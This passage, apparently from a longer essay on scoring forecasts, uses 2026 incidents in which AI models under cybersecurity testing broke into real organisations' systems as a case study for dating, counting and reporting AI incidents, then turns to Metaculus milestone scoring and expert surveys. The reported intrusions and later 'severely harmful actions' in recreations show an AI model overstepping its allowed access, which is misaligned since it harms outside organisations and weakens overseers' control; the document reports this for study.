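A group of cases from 2026 shows how much these choices matter. During cybersecurity tests, AI models made by Anthropic, Meta and Google entered the computer systems of real organisations without permission. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for their developers, had built the test environments. The models were supposed to attack simulated targets, but an error had given them internet access.

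### Event, discovery and disclosure

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of the three to April. Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into another company's systems. It had found all three by the next day and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, Anthropic discovered that its search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Infosecurity Magazine dates the disclosure of the fourth incident to 9 September.

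Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reports that Google's model entered the systems of three companies in May and that Google confirmed this on 18 September. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified the relevant AI developers in late July. Meta disclosed its incident on 5 August, according to a letter to the company from US senator Blunt Rochester (2026). The date of Meta's test is less clear, but it was probably before 30 July, because Irregular reports in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it fixed the problem before Anthropic's disclosure on that day.

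| | Happened | Discovered | Disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April 2026 or later | 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | 9 September |
| Meta | Probably before 30 July | Probably late July | 5 August |
| Google | May | By late July | 18 September |

Anthropic disclosed its earliest incident last. Suppose that on 1 January 2026, forecasters A and B from the running example, with means of 2 and 5 years, had predicted when a Claude model would first enter a real outside system during a test, with a cut-off of 30 June. If the grader uses the date of the event, which was in mid-January, the censored log scores are 0.71 for A and 1.62 for B, so A wins. If the grader uses the date of discovery or disclosure, the incident falls after the cut-off, and B wins with a score of 0.10 to A's 0.25.

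The score is also unstable because the known event date can change. On 1 July, a grader would have recorded no event and put B ahead. On 30 July, the date of the first known incident moved to April, which changed the scores to about 0.84 and 1.67. The fourth disclosure then moved the date to January. With a cut-off at the end of the year, the choice of date matters less, because A wins with either one.

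Someone who wants to know how risky the tests are should use the event date and wait before grading. The longest delay between event and disclosure here was about eight months, so waiting at least a year seems reasonable. The insurers' method for estimating unreported claims wouldn't work well, because it relies on a stable pattern of delays, and these delays ended within weeks of each other after one company's disclosure led others to search their records. The disclosure date gives a final answer sooner, but the forecast then depends partly on how quickly companies search their records and publish what they find.

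A grader can still score a case like Meta's without an exact date. If the event happened between 1 January and 30 July, the log score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to that period. The score is 1.39 for A and 2.22 for B.

### One incident or eight?

Anthropic counts four incidents across seven test runs, because four of the runs attacked the same organisation. Google's cases add three and Meta's adds one, for a total of eight. A grader who counts developers would get three. Irregular regards all the later disclosures as the same underlying issue that Anthropic reported on 30 July, and "not materially separate incidents", which would make the count one. However, Anthropic says that each of its first three incidents involved a different test scenario.

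If one forecaster expected 2 such incidents in 2026 and another expected 6, their Poisson log scores would depend heavily on how many occurred.

| Incidents counted | Forecast of 2 | Forecast of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1, by underlying issue | 1.31 | 4.21 |
| 3, by developer | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| 8, as the companies count them | −3.55 | −8.33 |

These counts are all valid, but they suit different purposes. An insurer that pays each affected organisation needs a count of victims, while a regulator who wants to know how often safeguards fail would learn more from a count of causes.

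A definition also has to settle borderline cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, in which a Claude model took unauthorised actions online during a test. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The incident counts for a question about unauthorised actions during tests, but not for one about models that got online because of an error.

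### How much testing took place

Anthropic's reports are unusual because they include exposure. The first search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, and six of those runs, about 1 in 23,500, led to incidents. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity, and found the same four incidents. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million.

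In the next 100,000 runs, a forecaster would expect about four runs with incidents using the first rate and 0.0015 using the second. Both calculations are correct for the transcripts they cover, but only the first is relevant to tests like those in which the incidents occurred. Irregular gives a third figure for several developers' models, fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its "advanced simulations".

Runs are also an imperfect measure of exposure, and hours or steps would be better. The runs that led to incidents each involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Irregular says the problems usually appeared late, often after hundreds of steps. A thousand short runs may therefore carry less risk than a hundred long ones. The number of runs at Google would help too, but neither Sabin's report nor Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) gives it.

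### What the incident records contain

Graders would rather take outcomes from an existing record than assemble them from company announcements. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main definitions and reporting rules.

| Record | What counts | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Alleged harm or near harm involving an AI system | Members of the public | None |
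| OECD monitor | Harm to health, rights, property, communities, the environment or critical infrastructure | The monitor tracks news reports | None |
| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | The AI provider | 2 to 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Certain events involving injury or catastrophic harm, and some cases of deception by a model | The developer of a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |

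The AI Incident Database has the broadest definition, but its dates need checking. Its *Muse Spark 1.1* page dates Meta's case 5 August, the day Meta disclosed it. A grader who used that date would unintentionally score forecasts of when the incident was disclosed rather than when it happened.

The OECD's monitor has at least three entries, with AI-generated summaries, for the same Meta case. *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says that no damage occurred, while *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) mentions changes to the other company's system. The third, *Meta Fined for AI-Driven Harm to Children and AI Model Security Breach* (2026), combines the case with an unrelated court order. The number of entries therefore reflects news coverage as well as incidents, and a grader would have to merge duplicates before counting.

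The EU has two reporting duties. One covers developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk", the legal category for the most capable models. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay" (act legal, *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). Developers that have signed the EU's code of practice have 2 to 15 days to report, depending on severity (Future of Life Institute, 2025). They must then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

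The other duty, in Article 73 of the Act, covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) said this duty would start in August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the obligations for high-risk systems now begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

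It is less clear whether this delays Article 73. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, listed incident reporting among the affected rules when lawmakers reached their provisional deal. But Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* describes the postponed provisions as the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. Those sections include the rules for which systems are high-risk, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

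SB 53 covers fewer cases than its term "critical safety incidents" might suggest. Three of its four categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) examines whether OpenAI had to report its July case under SB 53 or similar laws in New York and Illinois, and concludes that the laws arguably don't apply. The case for applying them to Anthropic's incidents seems weaker still, because Anthropic found no attempt by its models to conceal what they had done. A forecast of the time to the next SB 53 report therefore concerns a much rarer event than the 2026 test incidents.

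Legal deadlines also don't guarantee that incidents are reported soon after they happen. The reporting period starts when the company learns of an incident, so a developer that discovers a January incident in August can report it seven months after it happened and still meet the deadline. The reports go to authorities, and outside graders could use them only if the authorities published the reports or at least the number of incidents.

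Sidhu and colleagues list the common elements of incident reports as the timeline, the systems involved, the causes and the impact. These elements don't include exposure, meaning how much people used AI. A count of such reports can therefore show that reported incidents doubled, but it can't show whether AI became riskier, people used it more or reporters paid more attention.

Sidhu and colleagues call the analysis of AI incidents "nascent" and say existing work mainly covers causes and general patterns. They cite incident forecasting in epidemiology, aviation, cybersecurity and shipping, but no scored forecast of AI incidents. They list two open problems: how to adapt methods from these fields, and how to use forecasts to detect signs of new kinds of failure. The second problem is harder because past frequencies provide little information about a type of failure that has never occurred.

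### Definitions that change

The legal definition of an incident can change while a forecast is open. An early version of New York's law tied incidents to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The final version uses California's definition, which includes some deception that harms nobody. A forecast made under the early version could be far too high or too low under the final one, even if the forecaster understood the risk perfectly.

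The best approach is to copy the full legal definition into the forecast question and keep applying it after the law changes. Censoring the forecast on the day of the change would be simpler, but it would often violate independent censoring, because lawmakers tend to change definitions after serious incidents or when they expect more. The question should also include rulings on known cases, so that future graders have a precedent for similar ones. For example, it could state that Google's three break-ins count as one incident because they have the same cause.

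Using several thresholds also helps. The same forecasters could give separate distributions for any unauthorised access, access that causes financial loss and an event that injures someone. Readers who disagree about what is serious could then look at the score for the threshold they care about.

### Growing use

Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with 40 challenges and has added more since. If testing or use grows, incidents become more frequent even when the risk per hour stays the same.

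Suppose an AI system averages 0.1 serious incidents per million hours of use, and people use it for one million hours in the first year, two million in the second and four million in the third. The expected number of incidents over the three years is 0.7, which gives a 50% chance of at least one. A forecaster who knew the risk per hour but assumed that use would stay at one million hours a year would put the chance at 26%.

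Forecasters can deal with this by giving two forecasts, one for the rate of incidents per hour of use and one for the number of hours. The grader scores the rate using the hours that people actually used the system, so a wrong guess about growth in use doesn't count against the rate forecast. Policymakers who need a date still have to combine the two forecasts, and errors in either will affect the date.

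The risk of an incident also depends on the type of use. Anthropic considers the behaviour in its incidents unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs Claude to carry out a cyberattack. If ordinary conversations make up most of the growth in use, total hours will overstate the growth in risk. Counting hours separately for conversations, coding and cybersecurity tests would reduce this problem.

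### Models replaced before they fail

A developer may replace a model before it causes a serious incident. Replacement is a competing event, like the early repayment of a loan. Suppose a model has an incident rate of 0.05 per year and a replacement rate of 1 per year. The chance that it causes an incident before its replacement is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

That figure is right for a question about one model, but it is misleading as a measure of danger to the public because a successor usually takes over the model's work. Anthropic's four incidents involved four different models, including an early version of Opus 4.6 and an internal research model, so following any one of them would have missed most of the incidents. A better unit to follow is the service or testing programme, which continues when a new model replaces the old one.

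A forecaster who follows the service can't assume the rate will stay the same, because successor models can behave differently. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of one incident in a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The forecaster has to predict such improvements, as well as new abilities that could make a failure more damaging.

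Developers sometimes withdraw a model when they notice warning signs, so treating replacement as censoring when estimating a single model's hazard raises the same problem as treating cancelled stock orders as censored. Recording the reason for each replacement would at least let graders compare routine upgrades with withdrawals over safety concerns.

### Warnings that lead to prevention

On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) also mentions a temporary halt in AI training, and Irregular disabled the evaluation that had caused the most concern. A forecaster who predicted in early July that such incidents would continue at the same rate might now look wrong, although the prediction could have been right if the tests had continued unchanged.

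Forecasters can reasonably be expected to anticipate how people will react to events, but reactions to the forecast itself are a harder problem. Suppose a company adds safeguards only if the forecast probability of an incident this year is at least 30%, and the true probability is 10% with the safeguards and 50% without them. No forecast can then be accurate, because any forecast of at least 30% makes the probability 10%, and any lower forecast makes it 50%.

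The Brier score no longer rewards honesty here. A report of 50% has an expected score of 0.25, and a report of 10% has 0.41. The best expected score, 0.13, comes from reporting exactly 30%, which is just high enough to trigger the safeguards, even though the probability is never 30%. Propriety assumes that the report doesn't affect the outcome, so switching to another proper score wouldn't solve the problem.

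One solution is to ask for one forecast with safeguards and one without, and grade whichever matches what the company does. The honest forecasts are 10% with safeguards and 50% without. But if the company reads the forecasts before deciding, the forecaster can still gain by exaggerating the risk without safeguards. The company will then add safeguards and grade only the 10% forecast, which has an expected score of only 0.09. In low-stakes tests, the company could remove this incentive by sometimes choosing at random whether to add safeguards and grading only those cases, but randomly leaving out safeguards against a serious danger would be hard to defend.

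Another solution is for a third party to keep the forecasts sealed until the cut-off, so the company can't react to them. This makes the scores reliable but the forecasts useless as warnings. A sensible compromise would be to use sealed forecasts of minor incidents to identify good forecasters, then publish their forecasts of serious incidents as warnings, without relying on the scores of the published forecasts.

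### A panel of 20 systems

These replies can be combined in a panel study that follows 20 AI services for three years, for a total of 60 system-years. Its organisers would fix the rules before it starts:

- The panel consists of named services. If a developer replaces a model, its successor stays in the panel, and if a service closes, its exposure ends on that day.
- Each company reports hours of use every month, divided by type of use, whether or not anything went wrong.
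- An independent group decides what counts as a serious incident under a fixed definition. Incidents with the same cause count once.
- The date of the event determines whether it falls within the three years, and grading takes place a year after they end.
- Forecasters give incident rates per system-year, which a third party keeps sealed until grading.

If a forecast gives a constant rate of m incidents per system-year, its total log loss over 60 system-years with n incidents is 60m − n ln m, the same formula as for earthquakes. The table shows the losses of three forecasts for different numbers of incidents.

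| Incidents in 60 system-years | Rate of 0.02 | Rate of 0.05 | Rate of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| 1 | 5.11 | 6.00 | 8.30 |
| 2 | 9.02 | 8.99 | 10.61 |
| 3 | 12.94 | 11.99 | 12.91 |

Two incidents don't distinguish the forecasts of 0.02 and 0.05. The data are only 3% more likely under 0.05, although that forecast predicts two and a half times as many incidents. The data are about five times as likely under 0.05 as under 0.10, but this isn't decisive either, because a panel of this size would have two or fewer incidents 6% of the time if the true rate were 0.10.

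A single disputed case could change which forecast leads. The forecast of 0.02 leads by 0.88 if the adjudicators reject one of the two incidents, and the forecast of 0.05 leads by 0.95 if they accept a third. The rules therefore have to settle questions such as whether Google's cases are one incident or three before anyone knows which forecaster would benefit.

The panel could still rule out much higher rates. A forecast of 0.5 incidents per system-year would have a loss of 31.4 after two incidents. But separating 0.02 from 0.05 with an average lead of 3 would take about 190 system-years if the higher rate is true and 260 if the lower one is. A lead of two standard errors would take about 670 and 490 system-years, respectively. A panel of 100 services could reach these larger totals in five to seven years, but by then the AI systems would probably be very different.

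These figures assume that incidents are independent, which the 2026 cases make doubtful because one testing company's error affected three developers. If each cause produced three incidents and the grader counted them all, the panel would need about three times as many system-years for a lead of two standard errors. Counting each cause once avoids treating its incidents as independent evidence, but doesn't add evidence.

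Scores can also mislead if some companies find a larger share of their incidents than others. Suppose two services both have a true rate of 0.10, but one company finds 90% of its incidents and the other finds 30%. The observed rates would be 0.09 and 0.03, and a forecaster who wrongly called the second service safer would score better than one who correctly called them equally safe. Anthropic missed an incident in its first search even though it was looking for exactly that kind of event. The panel would therefore need outside reviewers to search every company's logs in the same way, and to plant some artificial incidents to measure how many they miss.

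The most practical way to get more data is to include near misses, such as attempts to reach a real system that a safeguard blocked. Sidhu and colleagues note that other high-risk industries routinely monitor near misses, while AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. If near misses were ten times as common as serious incidents, distinguishing between two near-miss forecasts that differed by a given ratio would take a tenth of the exposure needed for serious-incident forecasts that differed by the same ratio. The scores would show who predicts near misses well, but whether the same forecasters predict serious incidents well depends on how often safeguards fail, which can't be determined from near misses alone.

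## AI milestone dates on a public forecasting platform

Near misses give graders more cases, but a milestone such as the first general AI system can happen only once. Graders can instead pool forecasts of many different milestones, which Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, has collected for years. As of July 2026, about 1,800 Metaculus forecasters had predicted when a developer would announce the first "weakly general" AI system, and their median date was 3 September 2027. About 1,900 had made predictions for the first general AI system, with a median of 8 November 2030. The ranges shown beside these medians, which appear to be the middle half of each distribution, ran from September 2026 to November 2029 for the weakly general system and from March 2028 to October 2036 for the general one.

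### The range and the log score

The question writer chooses a range of dates, and forecasters build a distribution over it by combining bell curves. If the upper end of the range is open, they can also give a single probability to all later dates. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* tell question writers to leave an end open if there is even a small chance that the outcome will fall beyond it. For example, a question about when SpaceX's Super Heavy booster would fly had a range ending on 29 March 2022. The booster hadn't flown by then, so the question resolved as later than the range.

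Metaculus rescales each range to a length of 1, so a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the range has a density of 1. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the log score for a date within the range is the logarithm of the density at that date. If the date falls after the range, the platform replaces the density with the total probability the forecaster gave to dates after the range. This is the censored log score with a cut-off at the end of the range, except that Metaculus reverses the sign, so higher is better.

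The Baseline score compares this result with an even spread. An earlier version of the FAQ gives the formula for a date within the range:

100 × [ln(density) − ln(baseline)] / 2.

If one end of the range is open, the baseline gives 5% to dates beyond that end and spreads the other 95% evenly across the range, so its density is 0.95. The table applies the formula to forecasts A and B, which have means of 2 and 5 years, on a question with a ten-year range.

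| Baseline score (higher is better) | Forecast A | Forecast B |
|---|---|---|
| Event at year 1 | +58 | +27 |
| Event at year 8 | −117 | −43 |
| No event by year 10 | −100 | +50 |

The FAQ doesn't give a formula for dates beyond the range. The last row assumes that Metaculus compares the forecaster's probability with the baseline's 5% and again divides by 2. On ordinary yes-or-no questions, the platform divides by ln 2. If it also used ln 2 for late outcomes here, but 2 for all others, the score would be improper, and a forecaster who believed there was a 20% chance of a late date would do best by reporting 42%.

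Scores on different questions aren't directly comparable. Doubling the length of the range would add about 35 points to both forecasts' scores for an event at year 1, without any change to the forecasts. Question writers can limit this problem by following the platform's advice to avoid overly wide ranges.

Metaculus also adds a uniform layer of height 0.01 to every distribution, so the Baseline score can't fall below about −230 when the outcome is within the range. Because this limits the forecasts and not the penalty, the score stays proper for anyone whose beliefs fit within the limits. The FluSight organisers capped the penalty, which made their score improper.

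Metaculus considered switching to a score that gives credit for near misses, such as the CRPS. Its users were split in a survey, and the platform kept the log score.

### Averaging over the life of a question

Forecasters can change their forecasts until a question closes, and Metaculus averages each person's score over the question's lifetime. A forecast that stands for two months counts twice as much as one that stands for a month, and the time before a person's first forecast is scored as zero.

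If the event happens early, the remaining time until the scheduled closing date also counts as zero. Metaculus illustrates the reason with an employee who has a performance review this week. He has a 20% chance of failing it and losing his job immediately. If he passes, he still has a 5% chance of losing his job at the end of the year. The honest forecast of a dismissal is therefore 24% this week and 5% for the other 51 weeks. A forecaster could instead say 99% this week and 5% afterwards.

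| Average Baseline score (higher is better) | Honest forecast | 99% in the first week |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged only until the question resolves | +36 | +68 |
| Averaged over the full year, with zeros after resolution | +56 | +48 |

The zeros fix each week's weight in advance. Without them, the first week would make up the whole average if the dismissal came early and only 1/52 of it otherwise, so its weight would depend on the outcome. Grading only early failures has the same fault.

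Under this rule, a forecaster who scores +100 a day on a ten-year question averages only +10 if the milestone arrives after a year. Averages over many questions therefore depend most on the questions that stayed open for a long time.

Time-averaging also rewards frequent updates. Suppose a forecaster enters forecast A and leaves it unchanged for two years. By then, 63% of the probability is on dates that have passed. Removing that probability and scaling up the rest would raise the Baseline score for any later date within the range by 50 points, although the forecaster has learned only that the event hasn't happened yet. Metaculus acknowledges that rewarding updates makes it harder to tell good judgement from diligence, and has considered scoring only the forecast in place at one early moment.

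Metaculus tournaments use the Peer score, which is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question. Prizes are proportional to the square of each forecaster's total. Squaring rewards gambles, because a certain total of 10 gives a square of 100, while an even chance of 0 or 20 gives an average square of 200. Metaculus considers the method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. AI milestones don't fit that condition well, because a single surge in progress can bring many of them forward.

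A forecaster can also improve a relative score without becoming more accurate. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a forecaster who opens puppet accounts and uses them to make bad forecasts on the same questions, so that her own forecasts look better by comparison.

### The record on AI questions

In 2023, Metaculus analysed its resolved AI questions, of which 64 were yes-or-no and 88 asked for a date or quantity. The Community Prediction is a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. The Metaculus Prediction, which the platform retired in November 2024, gave more weight to forecasters with good records and pushed the result towards more extreme probabilities. The CRPS is in units of the question's range, so 0.1 means a tenth of that range.

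| | Brier score, 64 questions | CRPS, 88 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Baseline | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The Community Prediction improved on the baseline by 17% on the Brier score and 44% on the CRPS, but both baselines are easy to beat. The Brier baseline always forecasts 50%, but Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* that only about 30% of Metaculus' yes-or-no questions resolve yes. If the AI questions were similar, always forecasting 30% would have given a Brier score of 0.21, about the same as the Community Prediction's. The CRPS baseline spreads its probability evenly over a range that the question's author deliberately made wide.

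In these results, the Community Prediction did better than the other aggregate on both the log score and the CRPS. Its average log score was 0.969 against 0.842, where higher is better, but its lead on the CRPS was small enough that Metaculus called the two aggregates roughly equal on that measure. When Metaculus published the results, a reader thought the two scores ranked the aggregates in opposite orders, because the reader had taken the log scores as losses.

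The two scores could still have disagreed, because they treat overconfidence differently. For example, one forecast might spread its probability evenly over ten years, while a second puts 98% between years 4 and 6 and spreads the other 2% over the remaining eight years. If the event comes at year 6.1, the second forecast has the better CRPS, 0.76 years against 0.95, because most of its probability was close to the actual date. But it has the worse log score, 6.0 against 2.3 (lower is better for both scores). According to Metaculus, the Community Prediction was already overconfident on the AI questions where it did worst, and making it more extreme would have added to the error.

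Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, reviewed 111 questions that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had commissioned in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of them had resolved unambiguously. The Metaculus Prediction at closing time had an average log score of 0.701, where higher is better, compared with 2.17 for all resolved date and quantity questions on the site. These scores mean that the geometric average of the forecast density at the outcome was about twice that of a uniform distribution in the tournament, and almost nine times site-wide. Narrower question ranges in the tournament, rather than worse forecasts, could explain part of that gap.

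About 70% of the forecasts scored better than a uniform distribution. Overall, the forecasts underestimated progress on AI benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. When all the questions were combined, the forecasts showed no bias, so a pooled test would have missed both errors.

Later contests had similar results for benchmarks. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gathered 169 forecasters, including subject experts and "superforecasters" with strong records on earlier questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. On four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical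 Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. Their log losses for that outcome are 3.8 and 2.5.

The experts were more accurate on the AI questions, but the two groups did about equally well over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters in both groups were no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend.

Forecasts made one year ahead were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people who answered an online survey. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, was 40%, and the best result was 40.7%. Their median was too high for the coding test SWE-bench Verified (88% forecast, 80.9% actual) and too low for the cybersecurity test Cybench (62% forecast, 82% actual). They put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at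 $16 billion, about half of the actual $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the actual share. The comparison covers only medians, so it doesn't show whether the forecasters were as uncertain as they should have been.

### Early dates look better among resolved questions

Most of these results concern quantities measured on a fixed date, such as a benchmark score at the end of the year, so the questions resolve on schedule whether progress is fast or slow. But a question about when an event will happen can resolve early only if the event happens early.

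The Olympiad question, for example, resolved surprisingly early, so it counted in the scoring record at once. If AI systems had failed in 2025, the question would have stayed open, and forecasters who had predicted a later date wouldn't yet have received credit.

Suppose 100 milestones each have a constant hazard and a true mean wait of 20 years. One forecaster correctly reports a mean of 20 years for every milestone, and another reports 5 years. After three years, about 14 milestones have happened.

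| Average log score (lower is better) | Correct forecast, mean 20 years | Early forecast, mean 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| The 14 resolved questions | 3.07 | 1.90 |
| All 100 questions, with a cut-off at year 3 | 0.56 | 0.78 |

On the resolved questions, the forecaster who expects everything too soon has a large lead. Including the 86 open questions reverses the order. Scoring only resolved questions is the same error that put the pessimist first in the simulation of product failures.

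Yes-or-no questions with a deadline have the same problem. "Will X happen before 2030?" can resolve yes in 2027 but can't resolve no until 2030. A record of resolved questions compiled in 2027 will therefore contain too many that resolved yes.

Annulment can add to the bias. Metaculus warns about questions that don't specify what would count as a no, and so can realistically only resolve yes or be annulled. Annulled questions aren't scored, so a forecaster's best strategy is to forecast yes with certainty.

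Metaculus' 2023 analysis covered only resolved questions and didn't separate dates from quantities, so the effect of leaving out unresolved date questions on its CRPS of 0.096 is unknown. A grader could avoid this problem by choosing one cut-off date for all date questions and scoring every forecast that was open on a given earlier day. In July 2026, for example, forecasters gave a chance of about 25% that a developer would announce a weakly general AI system by 23 September 2026. If no developer had done so by that cut-off, the grader could record a censored log score of −ln 0.75, or 0.29, without waiting for the milestone or the end of the question's range.

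### What a single deadline leaves out

News reports and AI benchmarks often reduce a date forecast to one question, such as whether a milestone will arrive by 2030. Suppose that two forecasters each give a milestone a 40% chance of arriving at year 3. The first puts the other 60% on year 6, and the second puts it on year 40. Both therefore give a 40% chance that the milestone will arrive by year 4. If it arrives at year 6, both get a Brier score of 0.16 on that question, but their CRPS values are 0.48 and 12.7 years, respectively.

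Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that this choice can reverse which forecasters appear better. They had 28 AI models predict the future of simulated worlds in FreeCiv, an empire-building strategy game. Some questions asked for a quantity, such as the size of an empire's treasury, and others asked whether it would pass a threshold. Merrill and colleagues then checked whether models with higher scores on general AI benchmarks made better forecasts.

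At the longest horizon, the more capable models tended to have better Brier scores but worse CRPS values. The rank correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.45 for Brier scores and −0.42 for CRPS, though the 95% interval for the CRPS correlation, −0.72 to −0.02, barely excludes zero. To check that the question format wasn't responsible, Merrill and colleagues also calculated Brier scores from the quantity forecasts, and the direction again reversed.

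The cause was the upper end of the forecasts. Each model gave five quantiles, and the more capable models raised their 90% quantile to follow rapid growth. When a war or another shock ended the growth, that quantile was far too high. The CRPS keeps rising with the distance between forecast and outcome, whereas a Brier score can't exceed 1. In a test on past hyperinflation, Claude Opus 4.6's response mentioned that a currency reform might stabilise prices in Brazil, but its median forecasts were about seven million times higher than the actual outcome.

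The same pattern appeared in simulated epidemics, where the correlation for the CRPS was −0.62. It didn't appear when growth was linear before the crash (+0.61). In historical data on measles, the CRPS got worse as capability increased at long horizons, while the Brier score hardly changed.

These were forecasts of quantities, so the study doesn't show that more capable models are worse at predicting dates. But using a single deadline for a date forecast loses the same information. If the deadline is 2030, the forecast doesn't show whether someone who expected the milestone later had 2031 or 2080 in mind. Merrill and colleagues recommend reporting a score for the whole distribution next to any score at a threshold. If forecasters will only answer yes-or-no questions, asking about several evenly spaced deadlines recovers much of the lost information, because the sum of the Brier scores, multiplied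 by the spacing, approximates the threshold-weighted CRPS.

A forecast for a single deadline is enough when the decision depends only on whether the event happens by then. For example, a government that must renew a contract in 2030 may only need to know whether a system will exist by that year.

### Forecasts that nobody can check for decades

A cut-off in 2026 can test the part of a forecast that covers dates up to 2026, but not the rest of a distribution that extends to 2060. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to reward such forecasts without waiting for the outcome. Forecasters predict other forecasters' predictions, and the grader scores them on how close they come.

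A grader could split forecasters into two groups, ask everyone for the probability of a milestone by 2060, and give each person a penalty of (x − m)², where x is that person's report and m is the other group's median. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by reporting their expected value of m.

This rewards accuracy only if people expect the other group to be accurate. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* describes the truth as a Schelling point, an answer that people choose because they expect others to choose it too. If the groups can't communicate and everyone thinks the others are trying to be accurate, the obvious way to coordinate is to follow the best available evidence.

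Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring by assigning forecasters to groups at random. Forecasters scored this way were as accurate as those who predicted real outcomes under a proper scoring rule, and both groups beat a control group. This is good evidence that people don't guess at random or coordinate on an arbitrary number. But the researchers could measure accuracy only on questions whose answers became known, so the result may not apply to questions about 2060, where forecasters have less evidence to coordinate on.

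The main objection is that the method can reward an error that both groups share. The squared penalty is zero whenever everyone reports the same number, even if that number is wrong. Suppose a forecaster has noticed evidence that others missed, believes the probability is 60%, and expects the other group's median to be 30%. She would expect a penalty of 0.09 for reporting 60% and none for reporting 30%, so she has an incentive to report 30% and keep her evidence out of the forecast.

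The Olympiad forecasts show how large a shared error can be. If a grader had used reciprocal scoring with the superforecasters' 2.3% as the target, a forecast of 2.3% would have had a perfect score and one of 50% would have had a penalty of 0.23. After the event, the Brier scores were 0.95 for the 2.3% forecast and 0.25 for the 50% forecast.

A more reliable group of forecasters would help, but such a group is hard to identify. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views on risks by 2100. A good short-term record therefore gave little reason to prefer one long-term view to another.

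*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) recommends reciprocal scoring as a supplement to ordinary accuracy scores. It also suggests using the method for judgements that have no outcome to check against, such as which explanations are most insightful or which precautions would most reduce a risk. For AI milestones, a grader could apply the censored log score to the part of each forecast that falls before a cut-off and use reciprocal scoring only for later dates. The grader should keep the two scores separate, because the first measures accuracy and the second measures agreement with other people.

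## Expert survey forecasts of AI milestones, scored in December 2026

Metaculus forecasters choose which questions to answer, so different questions attract different people. A survey can avoid this by assigning questions at random. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of this kind, which 2,778 AI researchers answered in October 2023. The survey covered 39 tasks, from folding laundry to solving a famous mathematical problem. Each respondent forecast when AI would be able to do each of four tasks, so each task received about 250 forecasts.

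### From three answers to a distribution

For each milestone, respondents gave three points on a probability distribution rather than a full distribution. Half gave the number of years until the milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half gave the probability that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years (or 40 years, for one question).

This difference in wording had a large effect on forecasts of when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents who answered in years put the 50% date 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which wording produces better forecasts, so they gave both equal weight, which put the date 24 years away, in 2047.

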